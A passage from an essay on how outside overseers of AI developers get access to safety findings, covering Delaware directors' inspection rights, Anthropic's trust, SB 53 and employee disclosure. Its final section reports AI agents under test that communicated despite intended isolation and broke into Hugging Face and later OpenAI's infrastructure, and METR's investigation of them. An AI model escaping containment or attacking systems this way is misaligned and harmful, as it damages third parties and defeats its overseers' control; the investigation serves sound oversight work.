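The security clearance system shows that appeals can work, though slowly. In one case, a man applied in February 2017, but the Department of Defense (2019) did not send him its written concerns about his outside activities, foreign influence and foreign preference until August 2018. It later granted the clearance. In another Department of Defense case, officials doubted a man's finances and foreign ties and sent the matter to an administrative judge, who decided in his favour. These two cases don't show how often first suspicions are wrong, but both men would have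 lost if the first opinion had been final. An AI developer would need an appeal that takes days, because it could not delay a release for eighteen months while a rejected overseer waited for written concerns.

Clearing people before a dispute arises avoids most of that delay. It also makes retaliation harder, since the company doesn't yet know who will object to which model. The company could still favour agreeable candidates from the start, so early clearance works best together with an outside body. The company must also be unable to withdraw access at will. Removal should require new facts, such as a leak or an undisclosed payment, and the outside body should decide. Arbitrary removal could also create a security risk, because an overseer dismissed without explanation would have a grievance and still know everything they had read. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that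 the government can drive researchers towards hostile states by excluding them over their affiliations.

In the biologist's case, the company should pass its concerns to the outside body, which would ask what the brother does and whether anyone could use him to pressure the biologist. The body would ignore the articles. The trustees would separately check the biologist's investments, clients and job prospects, because a company cannot credibly certify that someone is independent of it.

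## Directors' right to see company records

If the biologist joined the developer's board of directors instead of its trust, the company would find it much harder to withhold the files. Other outside overseers depend mainly on what the company has agreed to show them, but a director has a right under state law to see the company's records and can ask a judge to enforce that right.

Directors have a right to see company records because, as Delaware courts reason, they can't meet their fiduciary duties without information. Those duties require them to act carefully and put the company's interests ahead of their own, and they can be personally liable if they don't. Anthropic has its offices in California but, like many large US companies, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its board.

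### What the statute gives directors and stockholders

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a director examine company records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury. The director has to show only that they hold the post, asked for the records and didn't get them. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. The judge can order the company to open its records and can set conditions on the inspection.

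This test favoured the director in *Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc* (Bouchard, 2019). John Schnatter, the pizza chain's founder, had resigned as chairman after Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur on a training call. He stayed on the board and demanded records of how the other directors had handled the matter. The company argued that he only wanted to clear his name. Bouchard accepted that Schnatter had a personal interest, but found that he also had a genuine concern about the board's conduct. Schnatter won access to records, including relevant texts and emails on the other directors' personal phones and accounts.

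Schnatter had asked for communications "referring or relating to me", but the judge limited him to those about changing his relationship with the company. In *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc* (Noble, 2016), two directors who only suspected their colleagues of meeting without them could not get the colleagues' private messages. A director who demands every document about an AI model could face similar limits. A request for the test transcripts behind a release decision is much easier to defend.

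Stockholders have weaker inspection rights than directors, and Delaware amended its law in 2025 to narrow them further. According to Faegre Drinker's *Stockholders Demanding Corporate Records*, the amendments responded to a concern that inspections had become too burdensome for companies. They took effect on March 25, 2025, and according to a guide on Mondaq, they apply to demands made after February 17, 2025.

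| | Director | Stockholder since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The company must prove an improper purpose | The stockholder must show a proper purpose and ask for records specifically related to it |
| Records covered | Books and records, and "other corporate records" | A fixed list, including board minutes, materials given to the board and three years of annual accounts |
| Records beyond the list | No fixed list applies | Usually only with a compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential |
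| Confidentiality | The judge may impose conditions | The company may impose reasonable restrictions and redact unrelated passages |

Managers could argue for keeping a dangerous finding from the board on the grounds that stockholders might then be able to demand it. The records stockholders may inspect include materials that directors receive in connection with the board's actions, which could cover a transcript in the board's papers. The risk is probably small, because the stockholder would still need a proper purpose and the company could redact whatever that purpose didn't specifically require.

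### Why managers can't decide alone

The leading cases mostly concern legal advice. Conversations between a client and a lawyer are usually privileged, so the client can refuse to reveal them in court. A company that can't use this privilege to keep legal advice from its own director will have difficulty withholding an ordinary test report.

In *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996), Moore had financed a buyout and received the right to choose one of the new company's directors. The other directors began leaving Moore's choice, Rogers, out of discussions about buying back Moore's shares. The judge held that the company's lawyers were advising the whole board, including Rogers, so the company couldn't keep their advice from him. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, traces this principle to a 1987 case and treats it as settled law.

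A board can also shut a director out by sending the papers too late. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (Laster, 2013), Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest stockholder, an investment firm that planned to nominate a rival slate for the board. Days before a vote on a major refinancing, the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. On a Friday, the company sent him eleven documents totaling 385 pages, and the board approved the deal the next day without his support.

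Laster called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that a company can't choose which directors learn what. The other directors objected that Kalisman would misuse the legal advice. Laster answered that fear of misuse doesn't justify withholding information, because a company can sue a director who breaks a fiduciary duty. He left open whether a company could refuse if it had concrete evidence that the director planned to misuse the information.

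In those cases directors withheld information from other directors. In *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020), managers withheld it from directors, which is closer to a dispute over a safety file. Two WeWork directors had sued the investor SoftBank in the company's name. The board then set up a new committee, which decided to drop the suit. The two directors wanted to see what managers had discussed with the company's lawyers about creating that committee. The managers replied that every director had a conflict of interest and that management needed to take advice in confidence.

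Bouchard wrote that no Delaware court had yet decided whether management could, on its own, keep a company's privileged information from a director. He held that it could not, because managers answer to the board and need its authority to limit a director's access.

A chief executive who decides that a finding is too dangerous for the board to see is claiming the same power that WeWork's managers claimed. The chief executive may have a better motive, but the court based its ruling on who had made the decision. A court would probably rule the same way on a safety finding, although none appears to have faced the question.

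### Agreements, committees and open conflict

In *Kalisman*, Laster listed three recognised limits on a director's access to privileged information. The first is an agreement made in advance. A developer could ask every new director to agree to read biological transcripts only in a secure reading room. Courts have not settled how far directors can sign away access to information they need for their duties, so an agreement never to ask about dangerous abilities would be much harder to enforce. A vaguely worded agreement may also fail. In *Richard Schoon and Steel Investment Company v. Troy Corporation* (Lamb, 2006), the judge refused to treat an old share purchase contract as a waiver of a stockholder's inspection rights because the contract didn't clearly waive them.

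Such agreements matter most for directors who represent investors. Delaware courts presume that these directors may share what they learn with the investor, partly because, as Laster put it in *FairXchange*, a human "has only one brain". If the investor also builds AI models, the director could pass a confidential finding to a competitor without anyone stealing it.

The second limit applies when the board openly forms a special committee, with the knowledge of the director it excludes. The committee can then hire its own lawyers and keep their advice confidential for as long as its work requires. A later order in Schnatter's case applied this rule in favor of Papa John's, according to *Director Not Entitled to Privileged Communications with Board Special Committee* (2019).

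An AI developer could set up a small safety committee in the same way. The cases protect a committee's legal advice, but it's unclear whether the committee could also keep the test results from the other directors. Laster noted that courts had not fully determined how much a committee must tell the rest of the board.

The third limit applies once the director and the company are so clearly opposed that the director can't reasonably expect to be represented by the company's lawyers. Disagreement alone is not enough. In *FairXchange*, the director Ira Weiss opposed selling the company to Coinbase and said he would vote against it. His colleagues quietly cut him out of the discussions but never told him they considered him an adversary, so the company couldn't invoke privilege against the funds he represented. By the same reasoning, a director who argues against releasing a model is still entitled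 to the company's legal advice about it, but one who sues to stop the release may not be.

Weiss sent a formal demand for records on December 7, 2021. The next day, a group of stockholders removed him from the board, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant". Former directors lose the right to inspect records, as Morris James' *Books and Records* notes in its summary of another Delaware case, so stockholders can end a director's access by removing the director from the board.

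### The duty to monitor

Directors who never see safety findings may breach their duty of oversight. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they never try to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

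The Delaware Supreme Court applied directors' duty to monitor their company to a safety risk in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no food safety committee, and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. The court allowed a stockholder's lawsuit against the directors to proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it and couldn't wait for managers to raise a problem.

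The risk of dangerous capabilities is arguably as central to an AI developer as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker, though no Delaware court appears to have ruled on this. Courts usually apply *Caremark* to legal compliance and hesitate to hold directors liable for business risks. A developer's directors could therefore argue that a danger threshold the company set for itself isn't law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, weakens that argument by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it.

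*Caremark* claims are hard to win because the plaintiff must prove bad faith. A director who asks for the test results, is refused and contests the refusal would very probably be safe from liability. The risk is greater for a director who accepts the refusal and keeps approving releases, because a court might conclude that the director chose not to know. Managers who withhold findings also risk liability, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to the board.

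Not every director has to read every transcript. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a board committee, or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, so one director with scientific training could read the file with a biologist and report to the others. The law also protects good-faith reliance on managers, but a court might doubt the good faith of directors who relied on a summary that managers wouldn't let anyone check.

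### OpenAI's board in 2023

Directors can make little use of a right to inspect records if they don't know which records to ask for. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

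Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. According to Hagey, Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one.

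OpenAI's new directors gave a different account. They hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later answered Toner in The Economist. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming, and that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

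The review addresses why the directors acted. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't tell how closely the firm examined whether the safety information the directors had received was accurate.

A Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders then controlled OpenAI and ran the business through subsidiaries. Delaware applies most of its corporate statute to such companies, and the 1987 case behind the decisions on privileged advice concerned one of them. Section 220(d) therefore very probably covered OpenAI's directors, although they owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, not to investors. It is less certain that they could have used it to inspect safety records held only by a subsidiary, because section 220(d) doesn't mention subsidiaries.

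The directors never tested this in court. A board majority that distrusts a chief executive can demand documents from the executive or replace them, so a lawsuit under section 220 mainly helps a director whose colleagues side with management.

### Testing the claim that a finding is too dangerous for the board

Suppose the biologist becomes a director of the invented company and asks for the transcripts of the biological tests. The chief executive replies that they are too dangerous for any director to read.

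No reported Delaware decision appears to accept information hazard as a reason to refuse a director access to company records. The cases concern money, competition and personal feuds, so any answer about a transcript containing weapons information has to be inferred from them.

The proper-purpose test fits the chief executive's argument poorly because it concerns the director's motive. In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services, Inc* (LeGrow, 2016), one of the rare cases that a company won, Louis Bizzari had helped his father's competing waste business and tried to recruit his own company's employees for it. He was furious that his wife had begun a relationship with their business partner, and he testified falsely at the trial. LeGrow concluded that opening the records would help him breach his duties. The director in *Schoon* lost because he stood to earn up to $500,000 for selling an investor's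 shares and hadn't disclosed that interest.

Both companies won with evidence about the person who was asking. If a transcript would be dangerous in anyone's hands, that danger isn't evidence of why this biologist wants it. The company would need evidence that the biologist planned to leak it, sell it or use it against the company. A director who behaves badly in the lawsuit can still win. In one case, a magistrate of the Delaware Court of Chancery recommended making a director prove his own good purpose because he had withheld evidence, and then found that he had proved it.

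The test could still limit which records the biologist sees. A judge could refuse a request for the software flaw's location or a copy of the weights on the ground that neither is related to judging a biological threshold. The judge would then not have to decide whether hazard is a defence.

The court's power to impose conditions addresses the chief executive's concern better, though judges have used it cautiously. In *Kortüm v. Webasto Sunroofs, Inc* (Jacobs, 2000), a joint venture wanted to restrict who could help a director with an inspection, what he could copy and whom he could tell. Jacobs rejected almost all of these restrictions because the company hadn't proved a real conflict of interest. His reasoning would let a director bring a biologist to read the transcripts, unless the company could show that the biologist had a conflict. In *Schnatter*, the judge saw no need for a separate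 confidentiality promise, since directors already have a duty to protect company information.

The company's best reply is that these judges were dealing with harms that a later lawsuit could deter or at least partly repair. In *Kalisman*, the court answered the fear of misuse by saying that the company could sue the director. But a lawsuit can't recall a procedure for making a pathogen once the procedure has spread. A court might well accept this as a strong reason to control how directors read the transcripts. It is a weaker reason to stop them from reading at all, because a secure room with no copying would remove much of the risk.

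*Schoon* is a partial precedent for such arrangements. The company had offered to let the director read its records at headquarters, but he lost on other grounds and the judge, Lamb, never ruled on that condition. The investor wanted to show the records to possible buyers of its shares. For this, Lamb started from a tiered plan under which the company's closest competitors could receive some information only through an independent financial adviser, and could never receive product formulas. A judge could treat a weapons transcript similarly, by having a biologist read the most hazardous passages and report to the directors.

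The company would be in a stronger position if the board itself had openly adopted the reading rules and applied them to every director. If the board voted that none of its members should see the transcripts in any form, the biologist could still sue, and the result would be hard to predict. The vote would also be useful evidence for a future plaintiff with a claim like the one in *Marchand*.

A lawsuit might take too long, because a developer could release the model before the biologist won access. Schnatter waited about six months from his demand to the judge's decision, and Bizzari waited more than nineteen months. Judges ruled within days in *Kalisman* and *WeWork*, but on disputes over evidence in lawsuits that had already begun. Until the biologist wins access, their main leverage is to vote against the release, if the board votes on it, and to have the minutes record the reason.

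### When a federal law forbids disclosure

The chief executive has a stronger case for withholding the passage if a federal law restricts its disclosure. Section 220(d) is state law, and a state court can't authorise a company to break a valid federal law. Directors are therefore subject to the same licence and clearance rules as trustees.

The following is again an inference about how a Delaware court would handle such a case. The company has the burden of justifying its refusal, so it would probably have to identify the pages it withheld and the legal rule that covers each. The judge could order it to hand over everything else and apply for any licence it needed. If the Canadian from the invented trust sat on the board, that director might receive less information than the American directors, which *Kalisman* would ordinarily forbid. A biologist's summary for the whole board would reduce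 the difference.

A White House request without legal force would not have the same effect, and a confidentiality contract between the company and one of its suppliers probably would not either. Delaware courts recognise advance agreements only if the parties concerned made them, and the director would not have agreed to the request or the contract. The company would still have to prove that the director's purpose was improper, or persuade the judge to impose conditions.

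## What trustees and advisors may see, and what they may say in public

A director who can't get a test report can ask a Delaware judge to enforce Section 220(d), which covers only directors. Trustees and advisors usually have only a contract, so they may see what the documents that set out their role entitle them to see, plus anything else the company chooses to show them.

An advisor may have few rights under their contract. For example, a developer might hire a biologist to comment on its tests under a short consulting agreement with a confidentiality clause. If the company sends only the scores, the biologist can decline to give an opinion but can't demand the transcripts. An advisor who expects to need the transcripts should ask for them before signing. The advisor should also settle whether they may say publicly that they advised against a release. Otherwise the company can announce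 that it consulted an expert without revealing what the expert thought.

### The access agreement as its designers described it

Anthropic's trustees have a stronger position. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust, described an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The Trust shares the company's purpose of combining profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

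If the invented trust had the same agreement, it could ask for the scores and transcripts, which clearly bear on responsible development, but it would struggle to justify asking for the flaw's location or the weights. The word "resources" in the agreement may also allow trustees who can't interpret a transcript to ask the company to pay for a biologist or run another test.

The company may withhold information for certain purposes, and the lawyers gave two examples: preserving confidential customer information, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. Neither example is about danger. A transcript of the company's own test need not contain customer data, and copying it takes almost no money or effort.

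But these were only examples, and the agreement may include other grounds for withholding information, possibly public safety. If it doesn't include public safety, a company that wanted to withhold a hazardous transcript would have to argue that it was not "reasonably appropriate" for the trustees to read it. That argument is weak when the trustees have to rule on the danger the transcript records.

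A developer that wants the right to withhold material because it is hazardous should write that right into the agreement, and could use the demanding standard from the expense example. The developer would then have to show that the danger of letting five people read a transcript manifestly exceeded the value of their reading it. It would rarely be able to show this if it could offer them a secure reading room.

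The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. A merger would presumably qualify, but a model release might not, because management normally decides on releases and the board may take no action. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such questions. Trustees who want to see test results before a release should therefore make a standing request for them.

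The trustees' contractual right is also less secure than a director's statutory one. According to Morley and colleagues, the stockholders' power to override the trustees extends to the Trust's key agreements with the company. It is also unclear whether a trustee can demand records alone, as a director can. If the access right belongs to the trustees as a body, a majority satisfied with the scores could stop a worried colleague from getting the transcripts.

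The trustees could also argue that the directors the Trust elects may share company records with them, just as an investor's director may share records with the investor. The company could reply that these directors don't represent anyone in particular. No court appears to have decided the point, so the trustees would do better to get the company's written permission in advance.

### What the 2026 filing made public

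For three years, outsiders had only summaries of the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. After news reports gave dates by which the Trust would elect three of the five directors then on the board, the post's author wrote in an update that they were no longer worried about the undisclosed conditions for those seats, but were still concerned about investors' power.

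On October 7, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the Trust. Any such mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

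Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 exhibits include the trust agreement (99.1) and a founder agreement (99.2). Anyone can now compare the trust agreement with the company's claims about it.

Publication matters because small differences in wording can change a promise. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds an Oversight Board through a trust whose agreement is also public. In a 2023 amendment, the trust's founder and funders state that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts (Oversight Board, 2023). That is weaker than a promise to follow them, and someone who read only a summary might have missed the difference.

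The filed agreement, not the 2023 description, now determines what the Trust can do. A trustee should check its current wording on what trustees may request, what the company may withhold, what trustees must keep secret, and who can remove them. Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees serve one-year terms but did not mention removal during a term or a duty of confidentiality.

The access terms may not be in exhibit 99.1. Morley and colleagues described them as part of an agreement between the trustees and the company, but Rijo's inventory of the exhibits doesn't list a separate agreement. The terms could be in the trust agreement or in a contract that Anthropic hasn't filed. In the second case, outsiders still can't check the right that matters most when a trustee asks for a transcript.

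The filing partly addresses the 2024 criticism. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, critics should worry about insiders at least as much as about outside investors. Mowshowitz also concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The contracts can't establish whether he is right about that, because they don't show whether the trustees have asked for difficult findings or how the company responded.

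### Who can enforce the Trust

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children in a family trust, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it.

According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the filed agreement gives this right to the trustees, the company, the holder of the founders' special share and some outside shareholders. An outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and must keep at least 10% throughout the lawsuit. Someone who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 can't qualify alone before November 2027.

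The 10% requirement is also expensive to meet. Before the listing, Kahn cited reports that it could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a tenth would be worth $200 billion. The cost would be lower because some shares carry no votes, but few investors could afford it alone.

Suppose the company refuses to show the trustees a transcript and they accept the refusal. The company won't sue itself, and the founders who run it have little reason to object. A group of large investors might sue, but nobody has told them about the refusal. This lack of notice matters more than the exact percentage, because even a much lower threshold wouldn't help investors who don't know that anything is wrong.

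### Safety bodies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer power over releases than Anthropic's Trust. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's business. Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the risks.

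The same memorandum gives the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to attend meetings of the business's board and to receive the information that board gets about AI safety. This reduces the uncertainty about whether the nonprofit's directors could inspect a subsidiary's records. But the right covers only what reaches the business's board, so if managers show that board a summary, Kolter may need to ask for the transcripts separately.

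Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, while many of the other Foundation directors also sit on the board of the business. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2023 for sharing more information about what models can do, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer at the business. As an observer, he has no rights under section 220(d) at the business, so his access there depends on what OpenAI has agreed to.

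OpenAI's advisory bodies have less power. When the company set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, it said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The council can give advice, but it can't stop a release.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no public equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee. Its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* names internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that may review the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. Employees run these councils, so the councils are not outside overseers. Alphabet's own outside directors can ask for safety findings, but DeepMind is only one part of the very large company they supervise.

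Outsiders know much more about who is allowed to make decisions at these companies than about the evidence those people see. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little. A committee that has the power to halt releases can fail to use it because nobody has shown it a reason to.

### What a trustee can do about an alarming finding

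Suppose a trustee reads the transcripts of the biological tests and thinks the testers marked a dangerous answer as harmless. Management disagrees and wants to release the model next week.

The trustee should first ask for more evidence, such as the marking notes or a second opinion from an independent biologist. This is lawful and quick, and it keeps the finding secret. At Anthropic, the 2023 description supports such a request, and the trustees can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. The trustee should ask the company to delay the release until the review is finished, because a review that finishes later would be much less useful.

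Trustees can block a decision that needs their approval. The hypothetical trust rules on the threshold, so a majority of its trustees could stop the release. Anthropic's trustees ordinarily have no such veto. When they must approve a Risk Report, Sharma says investors should ask who ensures that the company gets this approval before proceeding, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust.

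Anthropic's trustees can also replace a majority of the board. New directors could demand the records under section 220(d), and a united majority could overrule or replace the chief executive. But one of the Trust's seats requires extra approvals to fill. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was empty, so the board had three Trust directors and three others. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive would have broken a tie, according to loops. The listing may have changed that rule, but a trust that wants a majority in an emergency needs to fill its seats beforehand.

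A trustee who resigns draws attention to the dispute but loses access to the evidence and usually still has to keep it confidential. The remaining trustees choose the replacement after consulting the company, so the resignation of a lone critic could leave the trust less likely to challenge the company. Resigning makes more sense after the trustee has tried everything else, or if staying would mislead the public into thinking the trustee approves.

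Speaking publicly is the riskiest choice, and its legality depends mainly on the trustee's confidentiality terms. A trustee who says "I opposed this release" discloses an opinion. One who says "The testers marked a dangerous answer as harmless" discloses a finding, but it would not help an attacker much. Publishing the answer itself could help someone make a weapon, and no dispute about oversight would justify that. A broad confidentiality clause could forbid all three disclosures, even though only the last is an information hazard.

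A better confidentiality clause could require trustees to protect hazardous details, trade secrets and personal data, but let them say whether they supported a decision, whether they received what they asked for and whether they resigned over a disagreement. The company would lose some control over its reputation, but the public gets little assurance from a trust if its trustees can never say anything that embarrasses the company.

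Because Anthropic is a listed company, an unpublished finding that would affect its share price is inside information, and a trustee who traded on it or tipped off an investor could also break securities law. Anthropic may still show the finding to its trustees, since a listed company may share inside information with people who have a duty to keep it confidential.

### What the public can infer from silence

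When trustees say nothing about a release, outsiders may assume they were satisfied. How reasonable that assumption is depends on how likely the trustees would be to speak up if they were dissatisfied.

Let *p* be the chance that the trustees have seen something alarming, and *s* the chance that they would say so if they had. If they never raise a false alarm, then after they stay silent the chance that they have seen something alarming is

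*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trustees are alarmed. If alarmed trustees would speak publicly 80% of the time, their silence lowers that chance to about 2%. If confidentiality and loyalty mean that they would speak only 5% of the time, their silence lowers it only to about 9.5%, and the public learns almost nothing.

When Zachary Robinson left Anthropic's Trust, Anthropic published a farewell in which Robinson praised the company's commitment to safety and public benefit. There is no reason to doubt that Robinson meant it, but the praise is weak evidence to an outsider because a company is unlikely to publish a hostile farewell on its own website. It is still some evidence, since an unhappy trustee could have declined to give a statement.

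Regular statements would be more informative. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. In the foreword, the president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Without helping an attacker, the trustees could use each commentary to report how many requests for information they made, how many the company refused, and on what grounds.

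A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts may formally decline to give an opinion. Readers know this is a warning, even though they never see the missing records. Trustees could agree on a similar statement with the company before any dispute arises, such as "We did not see enough evidence to judge this release." The trustees should control the wording and be free to publish it themselves, because the company might otherwise cut the statement when it mattered.

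### What developers have to publish

The public gets some information by law, without relying on trustees. California's SB 53 places its most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

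The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
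| What the developer may remove | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Who gets the full version | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years | The Commission's AI Office, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |

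SB 53 requires the developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. A reader may therefore learn that a redaction protects public safety rather than a trade secret. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

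The Code gives officials much more information than SB 53 does. The AI Office sees the material behind the public summary, which it must keep confidential, and can check whether the developer removed too much. In California, the developer keeps the full version to itself unless an investigation or a lawsuit leads to its disclosure.

Neither SB 53's redaction rules nor the Code's give a company a reason to redact a trustee's copy of a document. SB 53 permits redactions in documents that a developer publishes, and showing a document to five people in confidence is not publishing it. But SB 53 doesn't entitle trustees to the full version. The Code comes closer to doing so, because its signatories promise suitable resources, including access to information, to the people they make responsible for overseeing systemic risk. That would cover a board's safety committee, but it would cover a trust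 outside the company's management only if the company gave the trust such a role.

Trustees who have the full version can check the public one against it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented company plans to publish that its model gives novices no significant help, while redacting the transcript that worries the trustee, the trustee can ask the company to correct the claim without revealing the transcript to anyone. If the company refuses, the trustee could take the matter to California's attorney general, who enforces the law. A trustee should get legal advice first, because SB 53's whistleblower protections cover certain employees and probably not an unpaid trustee.

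The public version often appears only when the company releases the model. Trustees should therefore ask for the draft and the unredacted file together, early enough for the company to change the text or delay the release.

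## When employees may pass findings to an outside evaluator

An overseer who is entitled to a file still needs an employee to find it and explain it. Evaluators also learn a lot from talking with employees, including why the testers dropped a question, which result surprised them and what other records exist. These employees have usually signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, so they need its permission to answer.

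### What a permission has to settle

An authorised disclosure is one that the company has approved in advance. A clear approval comes from someone with authority over the information. It specifies the material, who may receive it, the channel the employee must use, and anything that must be removed first.

Suppose the invented company asks an evaluator to review its biological tests and appoints an employee as the technical contact. With written approval from the head of biosecurity, the employee may show two named evaluators the transcripts and marking notes on the company's own system until the release decision, after a colleague removes the location of the software flaw and any passage that needs an export licence.

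The employee could break these terms without meaning to leak anything. They might paste an excerpt into a chat app because the company's system is down, answer an evaluator's question about the previous model from memory when the approval covers only the new one, or mention that a manager disagreed with the verdict. In each case the company wanted the employee to help the evaluator, but it could still object to how the employee did it.

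These breaches differ in severity. The excerpt might contain instructions for a weapon, and the chat app might be easy to break into. The remark about the manager could embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker. A company could describe both as mishandling sensitive information, so an outsider learns little from that phrase alone.

It can also be unclear whether anyone gave approval. An executive who supports a project has not necessarily agreed to the release of a particular document. But employees cannot get approval for everything they say on a call, and if their managers know about the calls and never object, they will reasonably assume that the managers approve. Written approval for a category of conversations, with a named person to ask in doubtful cases, would protect both the employee and the developer.

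The company's approval doesn't replace an export licence or a security clearance.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

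OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. It also excluded a later break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure.

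The investigators read the agents' raw chains of thought in about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set.

They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they checked that the new set was complete by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other overseers could use the same technique when a company chooses which files to show them.

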